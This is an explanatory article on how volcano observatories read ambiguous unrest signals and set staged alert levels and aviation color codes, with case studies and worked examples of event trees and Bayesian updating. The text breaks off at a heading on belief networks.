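# Volcano alert levels: staged warnings when the signs are uncertain

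## What signs does a volcano give, and why are they hard to read?

A volcano alert level is a ranked public statement of a volcano's condition. Most scales run from background quiet up to an eruption that is imminent or in progress. The scientific observatory that monitors the volcano usually sets the level, mainly for people on the ground. About 200 million people live within 30 kilometers of a volcano that has been active since the last ice age, according to *Global volcanic unrest in the 21st century* (Phillipson, Sobradelo and Gottsmann, 2013).

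Officials have to act before anyone knows whether the volcano will erupt. Volcanologists use the term "unrest" for activity above a volcano's normal background, such as more earthquakes, swelling ground or more gas. Some unrest leads to an eruption within days, but much of it fades without one. A sign that comes before an eruption is called a precursor, but the same sign can also appear when no eruption follows, so scientists can often be sure that a sign is a precursor only in hindsight. People who study risks from AI face a similar problem when they try to judge from early signs whether AI is speeding up its own development.

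### How magma rises, stalls or erupts

Magma, molten rock with gas dissolved in it, collects in reservoirs in the Earth's crust. It may never leave them (National Academies, *Volcanic Eruptions and Their Repose, Unrest, Precursors, and Timing*, 2017). When magma moves into the rock beneath the surface, geologists call this an intrusion, whether or not an eruption follows. *Failed magmatic eruptions* (Moran, Newhall and Roman, 2011) distinguishes four outcomes: the magma stays deep, stalls at a shallow level, squeezes out slowly as stiff lava, or erupts rapidly and often explosively.

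Gas strongly affects whether rising magma erupts or stalls. High pressure keeps gas dissolved in magma, as it does in a capped bottle of soda. As magma rises, the pressure drops and bubbles form, which drive the magma upward faster. If the magma rises quickly, little gas leaks out, and the ascent can keep accelerating until the magma erupts explosively. If it rises slowly, gas escapes into the surrounding rock. The magma then starts to crystallize and stiffen, which slows it further and gives the remaining gas more time to escape. A fresh supply of magma from below or an opening fault can also help magma rise, while a strong rock layer can stop it or turn it sideways.

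A volcano can also explode without any magma reaching the surface. In a phreatic eruption, heat from below turns groundwater to steam, which blasts out old rock. A magmatic eruption brings new magma to the surface and can be far larger.

Volcanologists rate eruption size on the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), which runs from 0 to 8. Most steps represent about a tenfold increase in erupted volume, so a VEI 6 eruption produces roughly a thousand times as much material as a VEI 3. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) includes a chronology of eruptions at La Soufrière, on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. In it, the phreatic eruptions since 1690 all rate VEI 1, and the magmatic eruptions of the past 9,000 years rate between 2 and 4. Newhall, who worked on the response at Mount Pinatubo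 in the Philippines before its VEI 6 eruption in 1991, considers the size of an eruption even harder to forecast than its date (*Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn't*, 2021).

### The main signs

Volcano-tectonic earthquakes are the sharp shocks of breaking rock. Seismometers record how many there are, how strong they are and where they start. Magma breaks rock as it forces its way upward, but so do ordinary faults, and many volcanoes sit among active faults. An earthquake's distance from the summit doesn't show whether magma caused it, because magma can raise the pressure of groundwater along a fault and set off earthquakes up to several tens of kilometers away. Newhall recalls cases in which local scientists dismissed such swarms as purely tectonic. A large tectonic earthquake can also disturb a volcano. According to *A review framework of how earthquakes trigger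 volcanic eruptions*, the usual result is a change in unrest, and less often a magmatic eruption.

Long-period earthquakes have a low frequency and come from fluid moving through cracks and conduits. When the vibration is continuous, seismologists call it tremor. A strong increase in either suggests rising gas pressure in the magma, and Moran and colleagues count it among the best indicators of a coming eruption. But the fluid may be only hot water or steam. Even where magma is involved, swarms can end without an eruption, as shallow low-frequency swarms did at Shishaldin, a volcano in Alaska, from 2001 to 2004.

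GPS stations, tiltmeters and satellite radar detect ground deformation, a change in the volcano's shape that is often only a few centimeters. The ground rises when magma fills a reservoir beneath it, or when pressure increases in hot groundwater. *Caldera unrest driven by CO2-induced drying of the deep hydrothermal system* reports that interpretations of such uplift are very often contradictory. At Campi Flegrei, a caldera (a broad basin left by a collapsed volcano) beside Naples, the ground rose by 0.5, 1.7 and 1.8 meters in three episodes between 1950 and 1984, according to *The recurrence of geophysical manifestations at the Campi Flegrei caldera*. No eruption followed, and after 1985 the ground sank by about 90 centimeters before it began to rise again. Accelerating uplift is more worrying than steady uplift, which may mean that the magma has already lost much of its gas.

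Gas is the closest thing to a direct sample of the magma. Scientists measure how many tonnes of sulfur dioxide (SO2) and carbon dioxide (CO2) a volcano releases per day, often from an aircraft. A jump to thousands of tonnes a day is a serious sign. But CO2 tends to escape early, so its output may already be falling when the magma gets close to the surface. SO2 dissolves in groundwater and crater lakes, which volcanologists call scrubbing, and reaches the air only after hot gas has dried out a path. An increase in SO2 may therefore be caused by rising magma, or by a dry path opening for the first time above magma that has not moved.

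Steam and ash are the signs anyone can see. Heat and water can produce steam without rising magma, and Vulcano in Italy steamed strongly for decades, with changing gas output but little other unrest. Ash is more useful because geologists can examine it under a microscope. Ash from phreatic (steam-driven) explosions consists of old rock, while fresh glass in ash points to new magma. Most recorded phreatic explosions were not followed by a magmatic eruption, according to a 1992 review that Moran and colleagues cite. Repeated explosions are still concerning because each one weakens the overlying rock and reduces the pressure on any magma below.

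### Tectonic, hydrothermal or magmatic?

Nearly all of these ambiguities are about which of three causes explains the unrest. It may be tectonic (faults are slipping under regional stress), hydrothermal (hot water and gas are moving) or magmatic. The danger differs greatly between them, and Pritchard, Mather and colleagues (2019) note in *Thoughts on the Criteria to Determine the Origin of Volcanic Unrest* that specialists often disagree about the cause even at well-studied volcanoes.

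Some observations help to separate tectonic, hydrothermal and magmatic unrest. Tectonic earthquakes tend to line up on a known fault, often as one large shock with weaker aftershocks, and can occur without any change in gas. Hydrothermal unrest usually has a shallow source and produces plenty of steam with little SO2. Earthquakes that migrate upward from depth suggest magma, especially together with a deep source of swelling and a change in the mix of gases. *Understanding and forecasting sudden explosive eruptions* reports that gas ratios at Poás in Costa Rica shifted slightly five to six months before the eruptions and then unmistakably in the last two weeks. None of these observations is enough on its own to identify the cause, and Pritchard and colleagues add that magmatic and non-magmatic unrest can occur at the same volcano at the same time.

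In early 2025, more than 28,000 earthquakes struck between the Greek islands of Santorini and Amorgos, the strongest above magnitude 5. The area has a volcanic caldera, an active underwater volcano called Kolumbo and several large faults, two of which had produced earthquakes above magnitude 7 in 1956, and at first nobody could tell whether the cause was volcanic or tectonic. The research center GFZ's *Magma displacement triggered tens of thousands of earthquakes* (2025) describes how a German-led team traced the swarm to magma later that year. The earthquakes had climbed in pulses from 18 kilometers deep to about 3, and the seabed had sunk by up to 30 centimeters as magma drained from the reservoir beneath Kolumbo. About 300 million cubic meters of magma had risen and then stopped some four kilometers below the seafloor. The team was lucky that sensors for another project had been installed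 at Kolumbo only weeks before the swarm.

Other studies mostly agree. Tan, Ellsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Volcanic or tectonic origin?*, searched world catalogs for sequences with as many moderate earthquakes over the same length of time and found only a handful, all connected with magma. Hicks, Lomax and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the source of seismic swarms with Coulomb stress imaging*, also concluded that magma opening a crack fits the pattern better than fault slip. The preprint *2025 Santorini-Amorgos crisis triggered by a transition from volcanic to regular tectonic activity* instead attributes the start to fluids beneath the volcano and the later stage to ordinary faulting. The magmatic explanation looks much stronger, but the authorities had to respond to the earthquakes months before most of this analysis existed.

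### When the signs go quiet

Falling readings are often a good sign. When earthquakes, swelling and gas emissions decline together over weeks or months, the magma is probably losing the pressure that pushes it upward.

A sudden drop in activity over hours or days can mean that a volcano is nearly ready to erupt. Magma very close to the surface may have no more rock to break. Groundwater can chill the top of the magma into a hard shell that temporarily stops it rising and traps the gas behind it. Water may also flood a dry gas path and remove the SO2. In each case, the instruments record less while the pressure stays high or builds. Before the 2019 eruption of Whakaari, an island volcano in New Zealand, tremor began about three weeks ahead, the earthquakes quieted with a week to go, and the seal over the hydrothermal system started to fail 17.5 hours before the eruption. The Pinatubo team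 had to interpret a similar drop in SO2 less than three weeks before the main eruption.

Scientists have misinterpreted low gas readings. On April 6, 1980, the volcanologist Haroun Tazieff concluded from the very low sulfur dioxide (SO2) output of Mount St. Helens, in Washington State, that no serious eruption was coming. The volcano erupted catastrophically on May 18. Moran and colleagues now say that a lack of SO2 is not reliable evidence against an eruption, because groundwater may be absorbing all of the gas.

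Sometimes a signal seems to be missing only because it couldn't be measured. In April 2025 the Alaska Volcano Observatory (2025) reported that bad weather had prevented its gas-measuring flights to Mount Spurr, a volcano 120 kilometers west of Anchorage, for nearly four weeks. Satellites had detected no SO2 there for two weeks, most likely because of cloud.

### Failed eruptions, and how often unrest ends in a real one

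By then, Spurr was well into what volcanologists call a failed eruption. Moran and colleagues define this as magma that gets close to the surface, generally within two or three kilometers, but never comes out, even if phreatic explosions occur along the way. Observatories use the term more loosely, for any rising magma that stalls.

The unrest at Spurr began in February 2024. On March 12, 2025, the Alaska Volcano Observatory announced that an eruption was "likely, but not certain" within weeks or months. By then, SO2 emissions had risen from under 50 tonnes a day in December to about 450, and CO2 was at levels that had preceded eruptions elsewhere. Spurr was having more than 100 earthquakes a week, and the nearest GPS station had moved about 6.5 centimeters. The observatory thought the most likely outcome was an explosive eruption like those of 1953 and 1992, but it also listed a failed eruption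 as possible, since Spurr had had one in 2004–2006.

By late May the Alaska Volcano Observatory had concluded that the intrusion had stalled. On August 20, in its *AVO/USGS Volcanic Activity Notice* (2025), it returned the volcano to its lowest alert level and called the chance of an eruption in the near term extremely low. It had detected no ground deformation since March, so the swelling seems to have stopped around the time of the warning. The warning wasn't a mistake just because no eruption followed, since "likely" allows for that outcome and a single episode can't show whether the odds were right.

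A reasonable starting estimate is that about half of unrest episodes end in an eruption. Phillipson and colleagues reviewed reports of unrest at 228 volcanoes between January 2000 and July 2011. About half of the episodes at large calderas and at stratovolcanoes, which are steep cones, ended in eruption. The figure for shield volcanoes, which are broad and gently sloping, was 78%, but that was only seven volcanoes out of nine. Roman (2023), in *Global analysis of the relative timing of volcanic unrest and eruption*, classified over 4,000 reports and records covering 427 volcanoes from 2000 to 2022, and found that more than half of unrest episodes did not lead directly to an eruption.

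These shares depend on what goes into the count. The 2013 figures come from the 134 volcanoes for which the reports gave a duration of unrest, and 61 of those erupted. Among the 198 volcanoes with a known interval since the previous eruption, 135 erupted, or about two-thirds. The first count evidently leaves out many volcanoes that erupted but had no dated period of unrest. Counting by volcano over a long period also raises the share, because a caldera counts as having erupted even if it also had several episodes of unrest that ended without an eruption. The magazine Eos reported on a survey by Acocella and colleagues of 42 calderas between 1988 and 2014, in which all 42 had unrest and 31 erupted at some point.

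Unrest that ends without an eruption is also underreported, because scientists install instruments and publish papers when a volcano erupts but mostly move on when the unrest dies away. The true share of episodes that end in eruption is therefore probably below half. Moran and colleagues judge that most intrusions stall at some depth. An official needs an estimate for the particular episode, and observatories have probability methods for adjusting the average to the signs observed.

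The time between the first signs of unrest and an eruption also varies. In the 2013 survey, the median period of reported unrest before an eruption was 35 days for stratovolcanoes and 137 days for shield volcanoes. It was two days for complex volcanoes, which have several vents or overlapping cones, but that figure is based on only three cases.

### Who assesses the danger and who orders people out

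Scientists assess the hazard, but in most places someone else decides how to respond. Hincks and colleagues write that calling an evacuation is not the scientist's responsibility. In the Philippines that authority rests mainly with mayors and provincial governors, who may act on the advice of national agencies. The split makes sense because whoever orders an evacuation has to consider roads, hospitals, lost income and the harm of displacing people, and seismologists have no special knowledge of any of these.

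Officials often have to decide whether to evacuate while the science is still very uncertain, especially if people are to have time to leave in an orderly way (Marzocchi, Leonard and Anderson, 2025). Acting early can be expensive. Unrest at Rabaul in Papua New Guinea cost more than $22 million between 1983 and 1985, and the volcano did not erupt until ten years later. In the same period, the Italian authorities moved 40,000 people out of Pozzuoli, the town at the center of Campi Flegrei, because of earthquakes and rising ground. They never named an eruption as the imminent threat, because scientists could not agree on what was causing the unrest.

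## How do volcano alert levels and aviation color codes work?

Observatories have to summarize their assessment of a volcano in a form that a mayor or a pilot can understand at a glance. In the United States, a volcano with enough instruments gets an alert level for people on the ground and an aviation color code for aircraft. The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that operates the country's five volcano observatories, set out the criteria for both in *U.S. Geological Survey's Alert-Notification System for Volcanic Activity* (2006).

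### The four levels and the four colors

| Alert level | Aviation color | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Green | The volcano is in its usual non-eruptive state. |
| Advisory | Yellow | At least one measurement is outside the background range, or activity has dropped from a higher level but has not yet reached background. |
| Watch | Orange | Unrest is strong or escalating and an eruption has become more likely, at no particular time. Or an eruption is under way that poses limited hazards on the ground (Watch) or emits little or no ash (Orange). |
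| Warning | Red | An eruption is imminent, under way or suspected, and it is hazardous on the ground (Warning) or emits significant ash (Red). |

A volcano at Normal can still steam and shake, as long as the activity stays within the range that scientists know from its past or from similar volcanoes. Scientists may also come to treat activity as background after first finding it unusual. But they never assign Normal or Green to a volcano without instruments on the ground, because they can't confirm that it is quiet. The Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Volcano alert-levels characterize conditions at U.S. volcanoes* lists such volcanoes as "Unassigned". If a satellite or an eyewitness detects activity at one of them, scientists give the volcano a level and a color, then move it straight back to Unassigned once the activity fades.

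The line between Yellow and Orange is a judgment call, as Guffanti and Miller (2013) acknowledge in *A volcanic activity alert-level system for aviation*, and the criteria may vary from one volcano to another. For example, the USGS raised Mount Spurr's alert level and color code on October 16, 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March 2025, the observatory called an eruption "likely, but not certain", yet the volcano was still at Advisory and Yellow, even though the 2006 criteria define Watch, the next level up, in almost the same words.

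Watch and Orange can also be used either to forecast an eruption or to describe a small one already under way. They cover both situations because both call for close attention, and a volcano can move from one to the other with little warning, sometimes while hidden by cloud. But someone who sees only the word or the color can't tell which meaning applies.

In Alaska, a volcano raised to Watch and Orange is usually already erupting. Coombs, Cameron and colleagues (2023), in *The use of volcano alert levels by the Alaska Volcano Observatory*, reviewed the 488 notices that the observatory issued for 27 volcanoes between 2008 and July 2023. Escalating unrest was the reason for only 20% of the moves to Watch and Orange, and in the other 80%, ash or lava was already coming out. The observatory never raised a volcano to Warning and Red before an eruption had begun, although the criteria allow it.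 So Warning and Red there has meant that a large eruption is already happening, and anyone who waited for Red before preparing would have waited too long.

### When the level and the color part

The alert level and color code normally change together because growing unrest concerns people both on the ground and in the air. They can differ once an eruption begins and it becomes clear what the volcano is producing. The USGS gives the example of an ash plume that drifts into air routes but drops little ash on communities, which calls for an alert level of Watch and a color code of Red. A lava flow that is heading for houses but produces almost no ash calls for Warning and Orange.

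The option to set the level and color separately may matter less in practice than the design suggests. Coombs and colleagues found that the two matched in all of the Alaskan notices. This is a little odd, because many Alaskan volcanoes are remote, and an ash eruption at a remote volcano is very close to the official example for Watch with Red. Coombs and colleagues also list it as an open issue whether the US levels are the right ones for hazards on the ground.

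### The notice to aviation

The observatory issues a Volcano Observatory Notice for Aviation (VONA) when the color changes, or when the color stays the same but the volcano emits ash or its behavior changes in some other significant way. The notice has fixed fields, including the current and previous color, the volcano's position and summit elevation, a short summary of the activity, and the height of the ash cloud with the source of that estimate. If the observatory has no data on the cloud, it must write "UNKNOWN". A separate notice covers hazards on the ground.

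The VONA goes to the weather office responsible for aviation warnings, the region's air traffic control center, and a Volcanic Ash Advisory Center, which tracks ash clouds and forecasts where they will drift. An eruption column can reach cruising altitude within a few minutes, and an airliner may be approaching at about 800 kilometers an hour. The Alaska Volcano Observatory therefore phones the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Weather Service while a scientist is still writing the notice, which usually goes out within tens of minutes.

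At Orange or Red, the aviation administration alerts pilots and dispatchers, and the ash center in Anchorage checks its satellite images more often. Airlines can load extra fuel or arrange alternate airports. Guffanti and Miller point out that an Orange code issued before an eruption is the only official aviation warning of ash that is not yet in the air. The ash centers issue advisories only once an ash cloud exists.

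The color describes only the volcano, and the aviation sector works out the risk to each flight. Two volcanoes that steadily emit a little ash would both be Orange, even if one were near an airport and the other far from any air route.

### From Rabaul to a national scale

Indonesia had observation posts to warn of eruptions at Merapi, a volcano on Java, as early as 1934, but staged alert scales came much later. One of the first grew out of the unrest at Rabaul in the early 1980s. In *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn't*, Newhall credits it to John Tomblin. In 1985 a United Nations manual on volcanic emergencies included a similar set of stages, each with an approximate time to eruption and a recommended response. Fearnley and Beaven (2018) describe in *Volcano alert level systems* how alert scales have followed that one-way sequence ever since.

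The United States tried a staged scheme modeled on weather warnings at Mount St. Helens in 1980. It failed to capture the eruption's rapid changes, so the USGS replaced it with written statements, some describing current conditions and others forecasting activity several weeks ahead. These worked well at a volcano that had settled into a repeating pattern. Between 1980 and 1986, scientists gave accurate warnings of 19 of 21 explosions, some three weeks in advance.

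The aviation color code was developed after volcanic ash nearly brought down a Boeing 747. On December 15, 1989, Redoubt, a volcano 180 kilometers southwest of Anchorage, sent up an ash column at least 12 kilometers high. The plane was descending toward Anchorage when it flew into the ash cloud 90 minutes later, 280 kilometers from the volcano. All four engines lost thrust within about a minute and a half. The plane fell more than 3.5 kilometers before the crew restarted the engines, and it landed safely with over $80 million in damage.

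Scientists at the Alaska Volcano Observatory wanted a simple warning code for airlines. The head of the observatory proposed four colors at a staff meeting of perhaps 30 people, and the specialists there almost immediately expanded the scheme into a six-by-six matrix to cover every hazard. After the meeting, the organizers went back to four colors. They introduced the code on February 8, 1990, leaving out volcanological detail that pilots and dispatchers didn't need. The original boundary between Orange and Red was a plume height of 25,000 feet, because most flights over the North Pacific cruise above that.

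Redoubt also influenced warnings on the ground. Newhall recalls that it led him and other reluctant scientists to reduce their message to simple levels, and when Pinatubo became restless in 1991 they adapted Tomblin's Rabaul scheme for it. Those levels worked far better for people around the volcano than for aviation. In June 1991 Pinatubo's ash spread west across busy air routes, and warnings to distant aircraft were poor. The ash damaged more than a dozen planes, most of them over Southeast Asia, hundreds of kilometers from the volcano. A color code alone can't solve that problem, because it describes activity at the vent, and the ash cloud may be in another country by the time an aircraft meets it. By 1997 a worldwide network of nine ash advisory centers was tracking the clouds.

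Using one scale for two audiences also caused trouble. When an explosive phase at Mount Spurr ended on August 18, 1992, the observatory lowered the color from Red to Orange. That was correct for aviation, but ash kept falling on Anchorage for another three hours, and the change confused people there.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, endorsed the color code in 1997 and had its definitions rewritten in 2004. (Fearnley and Beaven date the adoption to 2005, probably meaning the rewritten version.) The new definitions dropped the 25,000-foot boundary, since ash is dangerous at any altitude. They also stopped describing Yellow as an increased chance of eruption, because a restless volcano may well return to Green.

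In 2006 the USGS replaced three different American scales with the current alert levels and aviation color codes. It took the terms Advisory, Watch and Warning from the National Weather Service, returning to weather vocabulary 26 years after a weather-style scheme had failed at Mount St. Helens. The USGS made the new system more flexible. Each change of level comes with a written explanation, and the USGS acknowledges that the terms and colors alone don't give people enough information to decide what to do.

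### Describing, forecasting and prescribing

There is no international standard for alert levels for people on the ground, and countries disagree about whether a level should describe what the volcano is doing now, forecast what it will do, or prescribe what people should do. Most scales mix these to some degree.

| Scale | What a level mainly expresses | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
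| New Zealand, since 2014 | The volcano's current state | Level 2: moderate to heightened unrest | Users have to look elsewhere for the forecast |
| Alaska's color code, 1997 version | A forecast with a time limit | Orange: eruption expected within a few days | Few volcanoes keep to a timetable |
| Japan, since 2007 | Action in specified areas | Level 5: evacuate | A change of level is also a judgment about people's safety |
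| Philippines | State, forecast and action, with a separate table for each volcano | Mayon, level 4: hazardous eruption possible within days, danger zone of 8 kilometers or more | One step has to fit several conditions at once |
| United States, since 2006 | Current state, plus a forecast in some cases | Watch: eruption more likely, or a minor one under way | The same word covers two situations |

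Japan's levels are the easiest for residents to follow. Level 1 is a reminder that the volcano is active. At level 2 people must stay away from the crater, and at level 3 from the whole mountain. At level 4 older people and others who need extra time leave the threatened areas, and at level 5 everyone there evacuates. The Japan Meteorological Agency chooses the level by estimating how far flying rocks, mudflows and pyroclastic flows (fast avalanches of hot ash and gas) could reach, according to ESKP's *Volcanic Alert Systems*, a summary from a German research network. The agency doesn't count falling ash, because people can shelter from it where they are.

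New Zealand's scale has one level for no unrest, two for unrest (minor, then moderate to heightened) and three for eruptions (minor, moderate and major). It doesn't include response advice, because the law and official agreements give that job to emergency managers. *Communicating the status of volcanic activity* (Potter, Jolly and colleagues, 2014) describes how the scale was developed. Potter's team interviewed 19 scientists and 13 users and watched scientists set the levels over about two years. The team also considered basing the scale on several other things, including the position of the magma. That might have been more informative, but one scientist objected that it would imply scientists always knew where the magma was.

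New Zealand also left forecasts out of its alert levels. If level 2 had meant "eruption expected within two weeks", scientists who saw strong unrest but didn't expect an eruption that soon would have had no way to signal it. Alaska had tried fixed time windows in its 1997 color code (weeks for Yellow, a few days for Orange, 24 hours for Red), but ICAO declined to adopt them because volcanoes around the world behave too differently.

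The argument is sound, but people can miss a forecast that appears only in the accompanying text. Some users told Potter and colleagues that they often didn't read a bulletin if the level hadn't changed, even though its text could warn of an imminent eruption. The old scale for New Zealand's frequently active volcanoes made this worse, because it had a single level for all unrest. One scientist complained that Ruapehu and White Island were already at level 1 and had "nowhere to go until it erupts". The 2014 revision partly fixed this by adding a second unrest level. This is probably its most useful change, since users make most of their important decisions before an eruption starts.

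The most ambitious scales are in the Philippines, where PHIVOLCS, the national volcano agency, publishes a separate table for each of six volcanoes, all running from 0 to 5. The tables give the signs for each level and what they probably mean. Most add recommendations, and all but Mayon's include conditions for lowering the level. At Taal, a volcano on an island in a lake, nobody may live permanently on the island even at level 0, and level 3 requires evacuating the island and certain lakeshore communities. Several tables also account for the fact that a volcano can go quiet before it erupts. At Mayon, for example, an abrupt drop in sulfur dioxide can count toward level 4, as can a sustained rise.

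The tables for Bulusan, Kanlaon and Mayon date from 2014, 2016 and 2018, and PHIVOLCS was still using the same numbered levels in 2026. On January 6 it raised Mayon from level 2 to level 3, after counting 346 rockfalls in the first six days of the month, compared with 599 in all of November and December, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Phivolcs raises Alert Level 3 for Mayon Volcano* (2026). The agency warned of possible explosive activity "within days or weeks" and urged residents inside a six-kilometer zone to leave, according to Interaksyon's *Philippines raises alert level at restive Mayon volcano* (2026). The Mayon table mentions weeks but not days at level 3, so the scientists adjusted the forecast to the situation.

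### One national scale or one for each volcano?

New Zealand had good reasons to want a single alert-level scale. Until 2014 it used two, one for frequently active volcanoes and one for volcanoes reawakening after a long rest. The same number could mean different things at two volcanoes, and nobody had defined when a volcano should move from one scale to the other. Giving each volcano its own scale would have required at least 15 scales, and largely the same small group of scientists and emergency managers would have had to remember them all. People may also respond faster to a warning in a familiar form, because they spend less time looking for confirmation.

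The argument against a single national scale is that volcanoes and the communities around them differ too much. Fearnley, who has studied the American change most closely, interviewed scientists and users at all five USGS observatories between 2007 and 2009. The pressure for a single scale came partly from aviation rules and from emergency policy after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and less from what each volcanic region needed. Several observatories added their own alert systems for local hazards that the national scale leaves out, such as volcanic gas in Hawaii and mudflows in the Cascades.

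People can also misread a shared label. Fearnley and Beaven describe an Alaskan pilot who was flying to Hawaii while Kilauea was at Orange. In Alaska, Orange had meant that ash might be on the way, so he expected a diversion or at least an advisory. He heard nothing, landed normally, and later learned that Kilauea was erupting with only a small plume. Orange was correct by definition, but he had learned a narrower meaning from experience.

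Supporters and critics of standardization disagree less than it seems. Fearnley and Beaven oppose further standardization but don't call for scrapping the national scale. They found that it worked because observatories also kept up their phone calls, meetings and local response plans. New Zealand merged its scales but kept the wording general and put the details for each volcano into its bulletins. The best arrangement is probably a common set of labels with separate criteria for each volcano, which is roughly what the Philippines has. Aviation, however, needs the same four colors everywhere because a pilot may cross several countries in one flight.

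Other places have divided their scales differently. For the volcano Popocatépetl, Mexico uses seven levels for emergency managers and only three for the public. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, the observatory has used levels that determine who may enter particular zones.

In *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, Papale argues that alert levels imply an ability to predict that scientists' knowledge of the volcano doesn't support, and he would replace them with explicit probabilities. This would separate the science from officials' decisions more cleanly. It would also require scientists to quantify their uncertainty and officials to decide in advance which probabilities they would act on.

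### How scientists set the level

Scientists use judgment to set alert levels because published criteria don't settle every case. The Hawaiian Volcano Observatory has no fixed thresholds, its geologist Natalia Deligne explained in an article carried by Big Island Video News. Its scientists look at the monitoring data and the volcano's past behavior, and usually discuss a change at length before making it. Taal's table includes numbers, such as more than 500 tonnes of sulfur dioxide a day for level 2, but it also uses words like "slight" and "elevated". In New Zealand the scientists vote on the level, though a duty officer can set it alone if an eruption has already begun.

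Voters also consider how people will respond to a change in level. Potter and colleagues found that when activity was close to a boundary, some New Zealand scientists held off voting for the higher level because they feared a false alarm. They knew which actions users had planned for each level, and waited for signs of shallow magma to avoid setting off a response they considered inappropriate. Others voted to raise the level as a precaution. The expected response therefore influenced the choice of level, even though the scale was supposed to describe only the state of the volcano.

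American scientists also face legal pressure, because a change of level counts as a formal warning under federal law. People who depend on the warnings often want them sooner and care less about the wording. One user in the Cascades complained that, during the unrest at Mount St. Helens in 2004, officials debated the exact words of a statement when they should have been telling people that something had changed. Phone calls let scientists share an uncertain judgment before they are ready to publish it. One New Zealand user of the levels told Potter and colleagues that in a local crisis he or she would call the scientists without looking at the table.

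Indonesia's volcano agency explicitly considered the number of people at risk when it set the alert level for Sinabung, a volcano on Sumatra. In 2013, Sinabung's eruptions were sending ash 7 to 10 kilometers high, which would justify the top level on most scales. But few people on the ground were in danger, so the agency waited to use that level until the lava dome at the summit was likely to collapse. This kept evacuations in proportion to the risk. The approach makes sense where an alert level leads directly to an evacuation, but it made the level a poor guide to how strongly Sinabung was erupting. A pilot approaching a 10-kilometer ash column would have needed a separate warning.

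## How do scientists estimate the chance of an eruption, and when is it high enough to evacuate?

About half of unrest episodes end in an eruption, but a mayor needs a probability for one volcano over the next few weeks, and ideally for one town. Volcanologists can break the question into steps, update a starting estimate as new signs come in, or extrapolate a trend. These estimates are rough, but they can still be enough for officials to decide whether to evacuate, because evacuating a town can be worth the cost even when an eruption is unlikely.

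### Event trees

An event tree is a branching diagram that leads from unrest through a series of events to a specific outcome, such as a death in a particular town. Each branch has a conditional probability, the chance of that step if the previous one has happened. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of the outcome at its end.

Newhall and Hoblitt (2002), in *Constructing event trees for volcanic crises*, illustrate this with an invented volcano, Montaña, that has just become restless. They estimate the risk that a man named Juan, who lives ten kilometers north of the summit, will die in a pyroclastic flow from a VEI 3 eruption.

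| Step | Probability, if the previous step has happened |
|---|---|
| Magma is causing the unrest | 50% |
| The magma erupts | 50% |
| The eruption is a VEI 3 | 15% |
| It produces a pyroclastic flow | 90% |
| The flow heads north | 30% |
| It reaches Juan's town | 20% |
| Juan is still there | 50% |
| The flow kills him | 95% |

The product is about 0.1%, which Newhall and Hoblitt compare to the yearly risk of a dangerous job such as logging. A full estimate would also include the risks from other eruption sizes and other hazards, such as mudflows.

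Most of these numbers come from past eruptions. Montaña has had eight eruptions in 400 years, which gives a 2% chance of an eruption each year. It has also had eight episodes of magmatic unrest that faded, so the chance rises to 50% when magma causes unrest. Scientists can estimate how likely each size of eruption is from the volcano's history or from the worldwide record, in which eruptions become about six times rarer with each step from VEI 2 to VEI 7. Records of earlier pyroclastic flows show how far a new one might travel.

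The estimate depends heavily on which records scientists use. Newhall and Hoblitt found that one or two in ten episodes of unrest at large volcanic centers with silica-rich magma lead to a magmatic eruption. Phillipson and colleagues later put the share at about half for large calderas. Switching from the first figure to the second would multiply every later probability in the event tree by at least two and a half.

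Scientists have used event trees in several real crises, including at Mount Pinatubo, where they showed one to officials in May 1991. Wright and colleagues (2019) describe trees for Sinabung in Indonesia. Event trees are useful partly because a team has to discuss each step separately, so people who disagree about the final number can find out where they differ.

BET_EF, a computer program from 2008, is a Bayesian version of the event tree. As Wild and colleagues (2023), in *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, explain, the program combines two estimates at each step. One comes from past eruptions and general knowledge, the other from current monitoring:

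combined estimate = γ × monitoring estimate + (1 − γ) × background estimate

The weight γ (gamma) rises from 0 to 1 as unrest increases. Once unrest is clear, the program uses only monitoring data to estimate the chance that magma is involved and the chance that the volcano will erupt. It gives a range of probabilities with a best estimate, so users can see how uncertain that estimate is.

Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, give illustrative figures for Campi Flegrei. In a quiet month, they put the chance of unrest at 0.8%, the chance that magma is the cause at 20%, and the chance that the magma then reaches the surface at 50%. Multiplying these gives a 0.08% chance of an eruption that month. For a hypothetical episode of unrest, they put the chance of an eruption at 20%, which is 250 times as high.

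### Updating on new signs

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, the form that Sheldrake, Aspinall and colleagues (2017) use in *Understanding causality and uncertainty in volcanic observations*:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a warning sign is the chance of seeing it if an eruption is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if the unrest will fade. A sign that is common before eruptions is therefore weak evidence if it is nearly as common in unrest that fades.

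As an invented example, suppose 100 out of 1,000 unrest episodes end in eruption, so the starting probability is 10%. Shallow earthquakes occur in 60% of the episodes that end in eruption and 30% of those that don't. They therefore occur in 330 episodes, 60 that end in eruption and 270 that don't, so detecting them raises the probability of eruption to 60 in 330, or about 18%.

Then scientists detect rapid uplift, which occurs in 60% of the episodes that end in eruption and 20% of the others. If the two signs are independent within each group, both occur in 36 episodes that end in eruption and 54 that don't. The probability of an eruption rises to 36 in 90, or 40%.

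But the signs may have a common cause. Suppose the same pressurized hot water produces both, and uplift never occurs without shallow earthquakes. Then all the episodes with uplift, 60 eruptive and 180 failed, also have the earthquakes, and the correct probability is 60 in 240, or 25%. Multiplying the ratios as if the signs were independent would still give 40%.

Rising pressure in a volcano can affect earthquakes, ground deformation and gas all at once, so scientists can easily mistake three related signs for three independent confirmations. To judge how much each sign adds, they need to know how often the signs occur together in unrest that fades without an eruption, but those episodes have the poorest records.

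### Belief networks and expert judgment

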